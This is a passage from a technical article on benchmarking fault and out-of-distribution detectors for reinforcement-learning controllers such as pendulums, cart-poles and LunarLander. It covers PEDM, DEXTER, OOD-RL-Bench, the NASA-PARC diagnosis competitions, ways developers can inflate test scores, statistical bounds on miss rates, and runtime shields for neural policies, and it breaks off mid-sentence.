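By 2024 the leading detector was the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), introduced by Haider and colleagues in 2023. It is a residual detector whose ensemble of networks predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's action. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier benchmarks had favored such detectors because most of the injected noise was independent from one step to the next. Dust on a camera lens, by contrast, causes similar errors in many consecutive readings.

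To imitate this, they generated noise in which each value depends on the one before:

Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh random noise and φ sets how long an error lasts. With φ = 0.95, the value Nasvytis and colleagues use in their illustration, half of an error remains after about 13 steps. They added this noise either to the controller's observations or to the plant's actual state. They also used a version in which an error carries over to every second step.

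Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics from a short window of readings. It passes them to a set of isolation forests, which measure how easily random splits of the data separate a new point from the normal ones. The researchers found that DEXTER detected lasting noise much better than PEDM did.

A year later, *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how close the latest reading is to the other nine. The team tested noise that reduced the controller's reward by 1, 25 or 50 percent, using 45 training runs and 100 test runs. With noisy observations on the cart-pole, ROC areas were between 0.51 and 0.62 for PEDM, 0.81 and 0.93 for DEXTER, and 0.84 and 0.96 for DEEDEE. DEEDEE beat DEXTER in two of the six cart-pole settings, tied in one and lost in three. On another task,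 DEEDEE took about two seconds to train and DEXTER took 20 minutes.

Aljaafari and colleagues wondered why DEEDEE could detect lasting noise without measuring how long errors last. Its average of ten readings probably explains much of this, because averaging mostly cancels independent errors but not lasting ones. With φ = 0.95 and fresh noise of the same size, the average varies about nine times as much as it does with independent noise, or nearly three times as much if the tester scales both kinds of noise to the same overall size. The new benchmark was harder for detectors that look one step ahead, but a moving average could solve much of it.

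DEEDEE does worse than PEDM on some tests. On a simulated robot arm with severe faults in the motor commands, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, and DEEDEE scored no more than 0.72.

### OOD-RL-Bench and the comparison with healthy runs

Danesh and Fern calculated the ROC area by comparing a monitor's scores before and after the onset in the same run. A monitor that ignores every sensor and outputs only the number of steps since the start would get a perfect ROC area of 1, because all its scores after the onset are higher than those before it. Choosing the onset at random doesn't prevent this, because the later steps in each run still have the higher scores.

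Real detectors can behave a little like a clock. A system may be harder to predict late in a run, for instance when a spacecraft touches down, so prediction errors rise without any fault. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, corrected for this by pairing each faulty run with a fault-free twin. For a replayed fault, the twin is the unedited recording. For a live fault, it is a second run with the same random seed and no fault. They compared the scores after the fault's onset with the twin's scores at the same time steps. The clock gives identical scores in both runs, so its ROC area drops to 0.5, the same as guessing.

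The plant was LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight measurements and four engine commands, rather than a pendulum. The same neural network, trained by deep Q-learning, controlled it in every run. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each run lasted 500 steps, and faults began at step 166.

The eight detectors included PEDM, CUSUM and one based on the disagreement among a group of networks. A fourth measured how far a state was from the average normal state, and a fifth measured how many normal states lay nearby (a density estimate). The sixth used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal data, and gave high scores to data the network reproduced badly. The seventh, a time-series detector, calculated statistics over recent readings. The eighth, the Lyapunov detector, measured how quickly the motion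 diverged from the most similar normal motion.

Mittag and colleagues also scored healthy runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. A detector without a time bias should get about 0.5, but the Lyapunov detector got 0.812, and five others got between 0.64 and 0.68. This bias inflated the Lyapunov detector's score on real faults, which averaged 0.901 under the usual comparison within each run but 0.539 when compared with the healthy twins. The bias can also lower a detector's score. The density estimate got 0.376 on healthy runs, so a comparison within each run would have understated its performance.

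PEDM had the best average area under the curve, at 0.874 after the correction and 0.935 before it. The table gives the best detector for each fault, with all areas calculated against the healthy twins. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy steps that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the steps after the fault begins. The delay is measured at each detector's own threshold, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the maximum.

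| Fault | Injection | Best detector | ROC area | False-alarm rate | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all measurements | Replayed | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Measurements dropping to zero at random | Replayed | Time-series statistics | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Some measurements shuffled in time | Replayed | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
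| Measurements shifted and more variable | Replayed | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Delayed measurements | Replayed | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Engine command intermittently stuck | Live | Density estimate | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| Every change in state multiplied | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
| Changes multiplied only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |
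| Multiplier rising over 200 steps | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |

The near-perfect results all come from edited recordings. Shuffling measurements in time creates jumps that no spacecraft could make, and a zero in the middle of a smooth signal is just as conspicuous. These may be trivial anomalies of the kind that Wu and Keogh criticised. A one-line check for jumps would show whether the time-series detector's task was difficult.

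Severe delay in measurements might be easier to detect in a live test than the replayed result of 0.697 suggests. In the replayed version, the spacecraft flew on current measurements, and only the recording was delayed. In a live pendulum test, the controller would act on the delayed measurements, so it can push too late and make the swings grow, giving the monitor a clearer sign of the fault.

For the fault that depends on the main engine, the labels may have contributed to the low score. Mittag and colleagues labelled every step after the onset as anomalous, even when the main engine was off and the spacecraft moved normally from one step to the next. If the engine fired on 30 percent of steps, a detector that recognised those steps perfectly but scored the others like healthy ones would have an ROC area of only 0.65. The actual share may differ, but 0.636 is not necessarily a poor result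 for a detector that looks at one step at a time.

The delays are a more serious problem for PEDM. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal runs, so it seldom raised an alarm even though it ranked faulty steps well. Its average delay over all nine faults was 272 steps, or more than five seconds at 50 steps a second. That is about 12 times as long as the example rod takes to become unrecoverable after its motor fails. The time-series detector had a lower average ROC area, 0.839, but its average delay was only 49 steps. A lower threshold would make PEDM raise alarms sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

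A stuck engine command was easiest to detect with the density estimate, which gave high scores once the fault had pushed the spacecraft into unusual states. On a pendulum, a similar alarm would come after the rod had started to lean, which may leave little time to recover.

### More controllers, and severities chosen in advance

The results above come from one plant and one trained controller. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained ten controllers for each of six systems and tested 15 detectors in a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. One of the systems was Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links. They set the fault severities without looking at any detector's results and kept the four kinds of fault that met their criteria on all six systems.

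When the researchers compared scores within a run, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in healthy runs. In a pilot study with this scoring and one controller, using the controller's actions as well as the states seemed to raise the ROC area by 0.09, but the gain was only 0.01 with healthy twins and ten controllers.

Mittag and colleagues' new detector compares how well one network predicts the motion forward in time with how well another predicts it backward. It had the highest average area under the ROC curve, 0.958, but a version without the backward network did about as well and raised alarms sooner. They therefore recommend the simpler version. This recommendation makes their results more credible, because the backward comparison was the paper's main idea.

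At a middle severity, averaging the scores over 20 steps added 0.04 to the area, more than any other reported part of the design. This averaging has a drawback for a pendulum, because 20 steps take 0.4 seconds at 50 steps a second, and the example rod with a dead motor has only 0.45 seconds. The detector also compares each score with the normal score for that time step. This works when all runs start the same way, but a pendulum that has been balancing for an hour has no matching time step in a set of short recordings.

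The choice of severity can make almost any detector look good or bad. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's area of 0.927 for multiplied changes was measured at a severity of 0.8, where each change in the state is 2.2 times its normal size. At a severity of 0.1, where each change is 1.15 times its normal size, the area is 0.608.

A tester can use the search method of Zhang and colleagues to choose fault severities by their effect on the controller. An outer search picks a change to the plant, and an inner search looks for the run under that change that comes closest to breaking the safety rule, or breaks it by the most. The result then guides the outer search towards smaller changes that still cause a failure. The tester could place one severity just below the smallest harmful change and another just above it. A monitor that predicts failures should raise an alarm only for the second.

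Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of eight systems with adjustable settings, including the cart-pole and adaptive cruise control, and reported searches on seven. On the cart-pole, they compared a hand-written controller with a learned one, varying two settings at a time. In three searches of 100 random changes each, they found 4 to 12 changes that made the hand-written controller fail and 21 to 23 that made the learned one fail. The smallest harmful change was 0.26 for the learned controller and 0.38 for the hand-written one on their normalised scale.

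Maps of the learned cart-pole controller's safety margin show local ups and downs, so a larger change is not always more dangerous. A tester who checks only a mild and a severe fault could miss a weakness between them. In a fuel-control system, the searches found no failures within the range that its developer, Toyota, had specified. A benchmark that drew its fault severities only from that range would contain only harmless faults, so it could measure unnecessary alarms but not missed failures.

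### An illustrative pendulum benchmark

On a pendulum, the tester can calculate many of these boundaries instead of searching for them. The following specification, which nobody has run, illustrates how. It uses the example pendulum, with a mass of 1 kg, a length of 1 m and a maximum torque of 2 N·m. The controller applies a torque of −2 m g l z, up to the motor's maximum, 50 times a second. Random gusts of up to 0.1 N·m keep the rod moving slightly, and a backup motor takes over within 0.1 seconds of an alarm.

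Each run lasts 30 seconds, and the fault starts at a random time between 5 and 15 seconds. The tester simulates 100 runs at each severity and pairs each run with a healthy one that has the same starting state and gusts. The tester uses another 3,000 healthy runs to measure rare false alarms. The tester fixes all the severities before testing any monitor.

| Fault or condition | Severities | Injection | Label for coming failure | Expected difficulty |
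|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in a spare angle sensor that only the monitor reads | 0.5 and 2 degrees | Replayed | Never | Easy |
| Biased angle sensor | 2, 5 and 7 degrees | Live | At 7 degrees | Easy at the initial jump, harder afterwards |
| Drifting angle sensor | 0.1 and 1 degree per second | Live | At 1 degree per second | Hard for a threshold on the angle, moderate for CUSUM |
| Delayed measurements | 2, 6 and 12 steps | Live | At 12 steps | Hard until the swings grow |
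| Dead motor after a nudge | \|z\| of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 | Live | Always | Moderate at 0.02, very hard to catch in time at 0.10 |
| Weak motor | 80, 60 and 30 percent of normal strength | Live | At 30 percent | Hard while the rod is nearly still |
| Motor weak in one direction | 70 and 20 percent of normal strength | Live | At 20 percent | Hard, because half the pushes are normal |
| Different weight | 0.5, 1.5 and 3 kg | Live | At 3 kg | Easy to notice, harder to judge whether it is dangerous |
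| Rising wind | Up to 0.5 and 1.5 N·m over five seconds | Live | At 1.5 N·m | Moderate |

The fault label is positive from the onset in every row except the last, because wind doesn't break anything. The tester has to decide whether a different weight counts as a fault or only as an unfamiliar condition. The labels for coming failure are predictions from the linear model, so the tester should confirm them by running each case without the monitor and checking whether the rod falls. The deadline for an alarm is 0.1 seconds before the rod becomes unrecoverable, because the backup motor needs that long. The tester has to calculate the deadline from the true state, mass and motor strength, since a faulty sensor would give the wrong time.

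Most of the severities follow from earlier calculations. The limit for delay is new, because it depends on this particular controller. Putting its gains into the delay equation gives a longest tolerable delay of

τ = π / (3√3 λ)

or about 0.19 seconds. This is less than half of the 0.45 seconds that the best possible gains would allow. At 50 steps a second, the rod stays up with a delay of nine steps and falls with ten.

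For the dead motor, the severity is the rod's state when the motor stops. The rod becomes unrecoverable after 0.74 seconds from a z of 0.02, and after 0.23 seconds from a z of 0.10. Subtracting the backup motor's 0.1 seconds leaves the monitor 0.64 seconds in the first case and 0.13 seconds, or about six steps, in the second.

Besides the one-line monitors suggested earlier, the tester should include one that outputs only the elapsed time. If it scores anything other than 0.5 against the healthy twins, there is a mistake in the scoring.

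Each fault in the table occurs alone. The table could also include the earlier combination of a 2-degree sensor bias and a motor at 60 percent strength, which are harmful only together.

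## What a third party adds to a benchmark

Anyone could run the pendulum benchmark specified above, including the company that sells the monitor. Running a test involves many small decisions, and a developer who controls even one of them can raise the score without improving the monitor. This doesn't require fraud, since most of the decisions look like reasonable engineering.

### Six ways to raise a score

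The benchmark requires an alarm within 0.64 seconds if the motor dies when z is 0.02, within 0.35 seconds at 0.05, and within 0.13 seconds at 0.10. A monitor that needs 0.3 seconds to detect a dead motor meets the first two deadlines and misses the third. With 100 runs at each value of z, it raises the alarm in time in 200 of 300 runs and scores 67 percent.

A developer who chooses the faults can raise the score to 100 percent by leaving out the most severe nudge. The developer can argue, perhaps correctly, that such nudges are rare.

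A developer who holds the test cases could program the monitor to raise an alarm at each known onset time. Even without intending to cheat, a developer can get a misleadingly good score by trying many versions of the monitor on the same runs and keeping the best. If 50 versions each miss 10 percent of faults in the long run, and their errors are independent, the best version will typically miss only about 4 of 100 test faults.

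Whoever runs the monitor controls how its delay is measured, so a developer can pause the simulation while the monitor computes. If computing accounts for 0.2 of the example monitor's 0.3 seconds, pausing cuts the measured delay to 0.1 seconds, and the monitor appears to respond in time at all three severities.

A developer who controls the threshold can combine the best figures from different settings. The CUSUM detector described earlier had an average delay of 0.2 seconds at its lower threshold and only one false alarm every 24 minutes at its higher one. Each figure is correct, but the detector can't achieve both at the same threshold.

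Payment can influence benchmark results even when everyone is honest. One laboratory might test dead motors at a z of 0.02 and 0.05, and another might also include 0.10. Both plans are defensible, but the example monitor would score 100 percent at the first laboratory and 67 percent at the second. A developer who pays for the test can choose the first laboratory, and a laboratory that wants more customers has a reason to make its tests easier.

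Finally, the publisher decides which results people see. A monitor that misses 10 percent of faults has a 12 percent chance of catching every fault in a batch of 20 runs. If a developer commissions ten batches, the chance that at least one will have no misses is 73 percent, and the developer can publish that batch and withhold the rest.

A public benchmark such as OOD-RL-Bench solves part of this problem, because everyone can use the same faults and scoring rules, and sceptics can repeat a published result. But developers who run it themselves still have the test cases, control the timing and thresholds, and decide whether to publish. An outside tester can take over these roles. The closest working examples come from fault diagnosis, where an algorithm must detect a fault and identify the broken part.

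### The NASA–PARC competition

In 2009, NASA's Ames Research Center and the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) held a competition in which the organisers tested algorithms submitted by developers. *First International Diagnosis Competition* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues) reports that twelve algorithms entered, seven of which used an explicit model of the system. Nine algorithms diagnosed a simplified version of a real electrical power system like those in spacecraft, six diagnosed the full version, and three diagnosed simulated digital circuits.

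For the power system, the entrants received a description and sample recordings, some with faults. The organisers then tested the algorithms on different recordings. They had injected the faults themselves, for example by tripping a circuit breaker by hand or altering a sensor's readings in software. The test on the full power system had 40 runs without faults and 80 with one to three faults each.

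*Empirical Evaluation of Diagnostic Algorithm Performance Using a Generic Framework* (Feldman, Kurtoglu and colleagues, 2010) describes the software that kept conditions equal. One program sent the recorded measurements and commands to the algorithm at the times given by their timestamps. It sent the record of injected faults only to a second program, which logged when each diagnosis arrived. The algorithm therefore had no access to the answers, and its developer couldn't control how diagnosis times were recorded. The organizers also kept the formal system descriptions short, because a complete model would have favored some methods over others.

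The organisers used nine metrics. Three measured false alarms, misses and overall detection accuracy, and two measured the time taken to detect a fault and to identify it. The others were the number of components wrongly classified, the cost of replacing the wrong parts, processor time and memory. The organisers ranked the algorithms on each metric, converted the ranks into points, and took a weighted sum of the points. The main results for the full power system were as follows.

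| Algorithm | Final score | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProADAPT | 83.2 | 7% | 14% | 6.0 s |
| StanfordDA | 81.5 | 33% | 5% | 3.9 s |
| RODON | 70.5 | 54% | 10% | 3.5 s |
| HyDE | 61.0 | 0% | 30% | 17.6 s |
| Fault Buster | 52.4 | 81% | 24% | 14.1 s |
| Wizards of Oz | 51.4 | 51% | 10% | 30.7 s |

No algorithm was best at everything. HyDE was the only one without false alarms, but it missed the most faults and was slow. Some of the other algorithms raised false alarms when the organisers commanded a relay to open, because the relay's sensor took a moment to register the change. The sample recordings had included examples of this harmless delay.

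RODON's false-alarm rate of 54 percent is consistent with dividing 26 false alarms by 48 runs, which are the 40 healthy runs plus 8 faulty runs in which the alarm came before the fault. The formula in the competition report divides by all 120 runs, which would give 22 percent. Readers can detect this discrepancy because the organisers published enough figures to reconstruct the counts.

RODON came third on the power system but was the official winner, because the developers of ProADAPT and StanfordDA had benefited from earlier funded work on the same system. RODON also officially won the simplified version, after finishing second to ProADAPT. On the digital circuits it finished last of three and returned no diagnosis for the four largest, but it won there too because the designers of the other two algorithms had helped plan the competition, and the organisers had used one of those algorithms,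 Lydia, to generate the test cases. The organisers published every score and the reasons for the exclusions, so readers can see both which algorithm did best and which result was independent.

The choice of weights was also important. The organisers considered several uses, such as aborting a mission, where fast detection matters most, and maintenance, where finding the right part matters most. They then averaged the weights across these uses. On the simplified power system, RODON scored 59.85 and an entry called HyDE-S scored 59.5. Moving just one hundredth of the total weight from classification errors to detection time would have put HyDE-S ahead. (Narasimhan, one of the organisers, had co-written the paper on HyDE, so it is unclear whether HyDE-S could have been the official winner.)

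HyDE-S and another entry, HyDE-A, used the same diagnosis engine with models built by different people. HyDE-A waited for the measurements to settle before making a diagnosis, which was sensible on the full power system but unnecessary on the simplified one. Its average detection time was 13.2 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for HyDE-S, and the two made about the same number of classification errors. A tester who configures another developer's monitor could easily make a mistake of this size. It is safer to let developers configure their own monitors, including the thresholds, and then freeze the settings before the test.

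Missed faults alone would have been a poor basis for ranking the entries. RulesRule, an entry with an error in its rules, missed none on the simplified system because it raised alarms almost constantly. The published rates imply that it raised a false or premature alarm in 47 of the 62 runs.

### The 2025 revival

After a long break, organisers revived the competition in 2025 with three new benchmarks. *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, by Pill, Jung and colleagues, describes them but gives no results. The 2025 organisers withhold more information from entrants than the 2009 organisers did, partly because algorithms in a recent competition on engine faults generally did better on the training data than on held-back data, a sign of overfitting.

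One of the 2025 benchmarks, LUMEN, is based on a rocket engine. Entrants receive a simulator in which they can inject 21 faults. The organisers keep a second simulator, with slightly different physical parameters, to stand in for the real engine. They give entrants only a few recordings of it running without faults, and they also use it to create faults they haven't told entrants about. If the symptoms of such a fault don't match any known fault, the entrant's algorithm should classify it as unknown.

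SLIDe simulates part of a power plant's steam line. It includes 16 process and sensor faults as well as cyberattacks, but the organisers provide training data only from normal operation.

LiU-ICE uses recordings from a real car engine on a test bench. Engineers created faults by altering sensor readings in the engine's control unit or by opening a valve to cause a leak. In the training recordings, every fault begins about two minutes into a half-hour drive, so a program that ignores the sensors and raises an alarm after two minutes would detect these faults almost perfectly. The organisers test the algorithms on secret recordings, possibly from different driving cycles, but these would expose such a program only if their faults start at other times.

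The total score in 2025 is the average of three numbers: one minus the false-alarm rate, the detection rate, and the average probability that the algorithm assigns to the correct fault once it has detected something. Pill and colleagues point out that an algorithm can score at least 0.3 by never raising an alarm. On LiU-ICE, an algorithm that always raises an alarm and divides its probability evenly among the four possible faults would score about 0.42.

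### Why an independent tester can still be unfair

An independent tester can still produce a misleading ranking. Pill and de Kleer's *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a system with four components, one of which accounts for 88.9 percent of faults. On a test with equal numbers of each fault, an algorithm that recognises only faults in the other three components would score 75 percent, and one that recognises only the common fault would score 25 percent. In use, the first would be right only 11 percent of the time and the second 89 percent. Weighting each fault by its frequency would fix this, if the frequencies are known. The pendulum benchmark above has the same weakness, because it gives every severity 100 runs.

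Some faults also produce identical measurements. Pill and de Kleer describe a chain of digital components in which only the first input and the last output are visible. If the output is wrong, any component could be faulty. On the pendulum, a sensor error and a weakened motor can slow the recovery from a push in the same way, so it may be unfair to penalize a monitor for reporting the wrong one. But giving full credit for either answer would reward a monitor that always reports a weakened motor.

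Pill and de Kleer conclude that testers should score algorithms by the costs they cause in use. Suppose an algorithm gives three parts probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent of being broken. If these probabilities are correct, an engineer who replaces the parts in that order will replace 1.5 parts on average before the system works. For a safety monitor, the main costs are failures and unnecessary interruptions. These costs vary between users, and Pill and de Kleer accept that a tester can't anticipate them all. But a tester can publish the time of every alarm and fault so that users can calculate their own costs.

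### The missing pendulum competition

Pill and colleagues' survey of diagnosis benchmarks covers chemical plants, valves, bearings, wind turbines, water networks and tanks, but doesn't mention a pendulum. A standing third-party benchmark of pendulum monitors may still exist in another field.

Competitions in two neighbouring fields come close to third-party benchmarking of safety monitors for control systems. Researchers in runtime verification, who build monitors that check running programs against formal specifications, held their first competition in 2014, but it was for software rather than physical plants. The ARCH competition covers physical plants with neural-network controllers, but it tests verification tools, which are used before the system runs. Given a range of starting states, a verification tool calculates which states the system could reach and tries to prove that none of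 them is unsafe.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such tools tackled 12 problems. In one, a car with a neural cruise controller follows another car that suddenly slows down, and the tool has to determine whether the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. In another, a rotating weight has to steady a cart attached to a spring. The inverted pendulum is also an established test in this field. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) compares its method with others on an inverted pendulum with a neural-network controller.

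The ARCH competition gives developers less control than a benchmark they run themselves, because all the tools run on the same hardware and the code and results are public. But the tools' developers help write the report, and participants choose the problems in an open forum. The competition deliberately doesn't rank the tools.

Tools run on the same hardware may still solve different problems. One of them, immrax, can't yet handle a controller that updates its command only at fixed intervals, so its developers treat the controller as reacting continuously. On a pendulum, this would leave a real source of danger out of the analysis, because the wait between updates acts like a feedback delay. A proof covers only the faults included in the model, so a verified controller may still need a monitor.

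An independent laboratory testing monitors on a physical pendulum would have to protect its equipment from the monitors' mistakes. Simplex offers a way to do this. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a prototype from the University of Illinois and the Software Engineering Institute that let developers upload untested controllers while the pendulum was running. As in other Simplex systems, a trusted controller took over when the pendulum left a restricted region.

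A laboratory could test a monitor inside the same arrangement. If the pendulum left the restricted region before the monitor raised an alarm, the trusted switch would save the equipment and the laboratory would record a late alarm or a miss. The trusted switch would need its own sensors, because an injected sensor fault could otherwise disable the protection as well. The restricted region would also have to be large enough to give the monitor reasonable time to raise an alarm before the switch acted.

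### Tuning to published failure modes

Publishing the failure modes lets developers tune their monitors to them. In 2009, Kurtoglu and colleagues acknowledged this risk for the digital circuits, which entrants knew in advance. The researchers didn't believe anyone had taken advantage of this, but they planned to add unfamiliar circuits in later years.

Some tuning is desirable. If dead motors are a real danger, a developer should make the monitor good at detecting them. Tuning is harmful when it exploits details that exist only in the test, such as exact fault onset times or severities. A tester can counter this by continuing to change those details.

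New random seeds change the gusts and onset times in every run, so a monitor can't rely on a stored list of onset times. It could still rely on the published severities, so the tester has to vary those too. In the pendulum benchmark, the weights are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 kg, and only the heaviest makes the rod fall. A monitor that raises an alarm for any weight above 2.5 kg would get all three right. But with the benchmark's controller, the rod falls once the weight exceeds 2 kg, because gravity's torque then grows faster with the lean than the controller's does. A tester who secretly added runs at 1.8 and 2.2 kg would find that the monitor's limit is too high.

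A tester can also combine faults. The benchmark's 23 individual conditions allow 234 pairs from different rows of the table, including the earlier combination of a 2-degree sensor bias and a motor at 60 percent strength. Some pairs make no sense, such as a dead motor that is also weak, but there are still too many for a developer to handle one by one. The tester would have to simulate every pair without the monitor to find out which are dangerous.

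All of these changes use failure modes that the tester already knows about. LUMEN's unannounced faults are a harder test, because the developers don't know what kinds to expect. But the organisers still had to think of them, so even a good result doesn't show how a monitor would handle faults that nobody has imagined.

Outsiders can't check hidden test cases for mistakes. Wu and Keogh could find the doubtful labels in the anomaly-detection collections only because the data were public. A tester can allow such checks by publishing the cases after each round and writing new ones for the next.

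Hidden cases also become less useful with every score the tester returns. A developer who can submit 50 versions and see each result can pick one that scored well by luck, without seeing the test data. ARCH gives developers immediate feedback through a submission server. This is less of a problem for verification, because a proof is valid however many attempts it took. A competition for monitors should limit the number of submissions or use fresh cases for the final score.

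### How many runs a claim needs

A monitor can catch every fault in a short test and still miss many in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 runs without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is still about 14 percent. After 300, it is about 1 percent. A single miss in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 percent, and the tester would need about 470 runs in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1 percent.

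The 2009 competition tested too few faults to measure miss rates precisely. On the simplified power system, ProADAPT missed one of 32 faults, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14 percent. RODON missed three of 31, but a difference of two misses is too small to show which algorithm is more reliable.

Larger tests are practical on a pendulum. On a physical rig, 300 runs of 30 seconds each take two and a half hours, plus reset time. The same number of half-hour engine recordings would take 150 hours.

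The bound applies only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance, reports all of them, and doesn't allow changes to the monitor during the test. If a developer fixes a bug after a miss, the count has to start again. The runs must also be independent. Replaying a deterministic simulation 300 times with the same seed gives the same result each time, so it counts as one run.

Dependence can be harder to see when a test has many runs but few distinct conditions. Suppose a tester picks 20 fault settings at random and simulates each 15 times with different gusts, 300 runs in all. If the monitor always catches the fault in some settings and always misses it in others, the repeats add no information. The tester has only 20 independent results, so the bound is 14 percent rather than 1 percent.

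The runs must also resemble the situations in which people will use the monitor. The example monitor with the 0.3-second delay would pass 300 runs in which the motor died at a z of 0.02 or 0.05, and the formula would put its miss rate below 1 percent. But if a tenth of real motor failures happened at a z of 0.10, its alarm would come too late in all of those, and its actual miss rate would be at least 10 percent.

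The formula doesn't apply to a search for the smallest harmful fault, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, because the search deliberately picks runs that are likely to cause a failure. A tester can use both methods but should report the searched runs separately and calculate the miss rate only from runs drawn at random.

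## What changes when the controller is learned

Replacing a hand-written controller with a neural network changes which recoverable states the controller lets the rod fall from. With the same rod and motor, the rod still becomes unrecoverable when |z| passes 0.204. For a written control law, such as a torque of −2 m g l z, an engineer can use the formula to work out the recoverable states from which the rod will fall. A network's output depends on hundreds or millions of numbers adjusted in training, and it can be almost anything in states that seldom came up in training.

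Suppose a network controls the example pendulum well except when z is between 0.15 and 0.20, where it pushes the rod outwards at full torque. The rod hardly ever reached those states in training, so the flaw barely affected the training score. Then a gust takes z to 0.15. A sound controller would bring the rod back, but this network makes it unrecoverable in 0.045 seconds, which is between two and three control steps at 50 steps a second. A second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, might have the same flaw on the left. The two networks would have equal training scores, and a benchmark that nudges the rod only to the right would find only the first network's flaw.

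A Simplex monitor that switches to a fallback at |z| = 0.102 protects against both flaws, because the network is never in control in the states where they occur. A monitor trained on recordings of the first network's failures might not detect those of the second.

### Sixteen networks and a longer platform

Networks that all do well in training can perform very differently under new conditions. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small networks to control a cart-pole, varying only the random seed. In training, the platform extended 2.4 units either side of the centre, the cart started near the middle, and all 16 networks earned high rewards. The researchers then moved the cart to a platform that ran from 2.4 to 10 units from the original centre, on one side or the other. In 20,000 test cases, 11 networks had low to mediocre average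 rewards and five did well.

The pole was no harder to balance on the new platform. The cart-pole's equations of motion don't contain the cart's position, so the pole falls the same way at 6 units as at 0, and the new platform was longer than the old one. Of the network's four inputs, only the cart's position was unfamiliar. A network that had learned to steer towards position zero would drive off the near edge of the new platform, which may explain some of the failures.

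A residual detector would probably miss these failures, since nothing is wrong with the plant. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise an alarm for all 16 networks, including the five that did not fail.

Amir and colleagues wanted to identify the good networks before anyone used them. For each pair, they used a verification tool to search the whole new region for the input on which the two networks disagreed most. They then repeatedly discarded the networks that disagreed most with the others, assuming that good decisions resemble each other more than bad ones do. The three networks that remained were all among the five good ones. The method would fail if most of the networks had learned the same mistake, and the proportion of bad networks depends on the task. On the mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, only four of 16 failed under harder conditions.

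These networks had only two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, and were trained on one platform. Training on several platforms would probably remove this failure, but a tester still wouldn't know which other unfamiliar inputs cause failures.

### Comparing the network's command with a safe one

One way to protect against unknown flaws is to check each command before it reaches the motor. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, built short programs called *shields* for this purpose. A shield calculates its own safe command κ from a linear formula and compares it with the network's command c. If

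|c − κ| > threshold

the shield sends κ to the motor instead of c.

The Aegis software first estimates a linear model of the plant and designs a linear controller for it. It then calculates the starting states from which this controller would keep the modelled plant safe indefinitely. If that set leaves out any permitted starting state, Aegis adjusts the controller and tries again. Finally, it runs the network with the shield to look for a threshold that prevents all violations with as few unnecessary interventions as possible.

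Shi and colleagues tested the shields on eight simulated systems, including two pendulums and two cart-poles. They compared Aegis with an older method, VRL, whose shields use more complicated formulas.

| System | Violations without a shield | With a VRL shield | With an Aegis shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 1 m long | 41 of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m long | 166 of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart-pole, network of 0.7 million neurons | 47 of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
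| Cart-pole, network of 7 million neurons | 96 of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The two cart-poles had the same safety limits, yet the larger network violated them twice as often. Each row describes a single network, so the difference could come from the network's size or from luck in training, as with the 16 networks above. The cart-pole could also violate the limits without falling, because they included a cart speed of 0.5 metres per second and a position within 0.3 metres of the centre, much less than the usual 2.4 units.

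Both kinds of shield prevented every violation in the test. If the 1,000 cases were independent runs, the true violation rate with a shield could still be as high as 0.3 percent. VRL's shields intervened about 1.5 times as often as Aegis's, averaged over all eight systems.

Comparing commands has a drawback, because an unusual command isn't always dangerous. If the example rod is perfectly balanced, one step of full torque moves z by only 0.013, which any sound controller can correct. A shield with a low threshold would still override the command.

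The safety calculation in Aegis covers the linear controller, not its mixture with the network. The threshold comes from trials with one network. Retraining the network may change how its commands differ from the safe ones, which could make the old threshold too loose or too strict.

### Predicting failure from the network's own estimates

Another approach is to look for patterns that preceded earlier failures, without changing the controller's commands. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) is a monitor of this kind for controllers trained by Q-learning. It uses only the controller's *Q-values*, which estimate the future reward of each action, and has no access to the network's weights or training data.

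The cart-pole passes through hundreds of thousands of distinct states, too many for a simple model to learn one by one. SMARLA therefore groups states in which the network gives similar estimates. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

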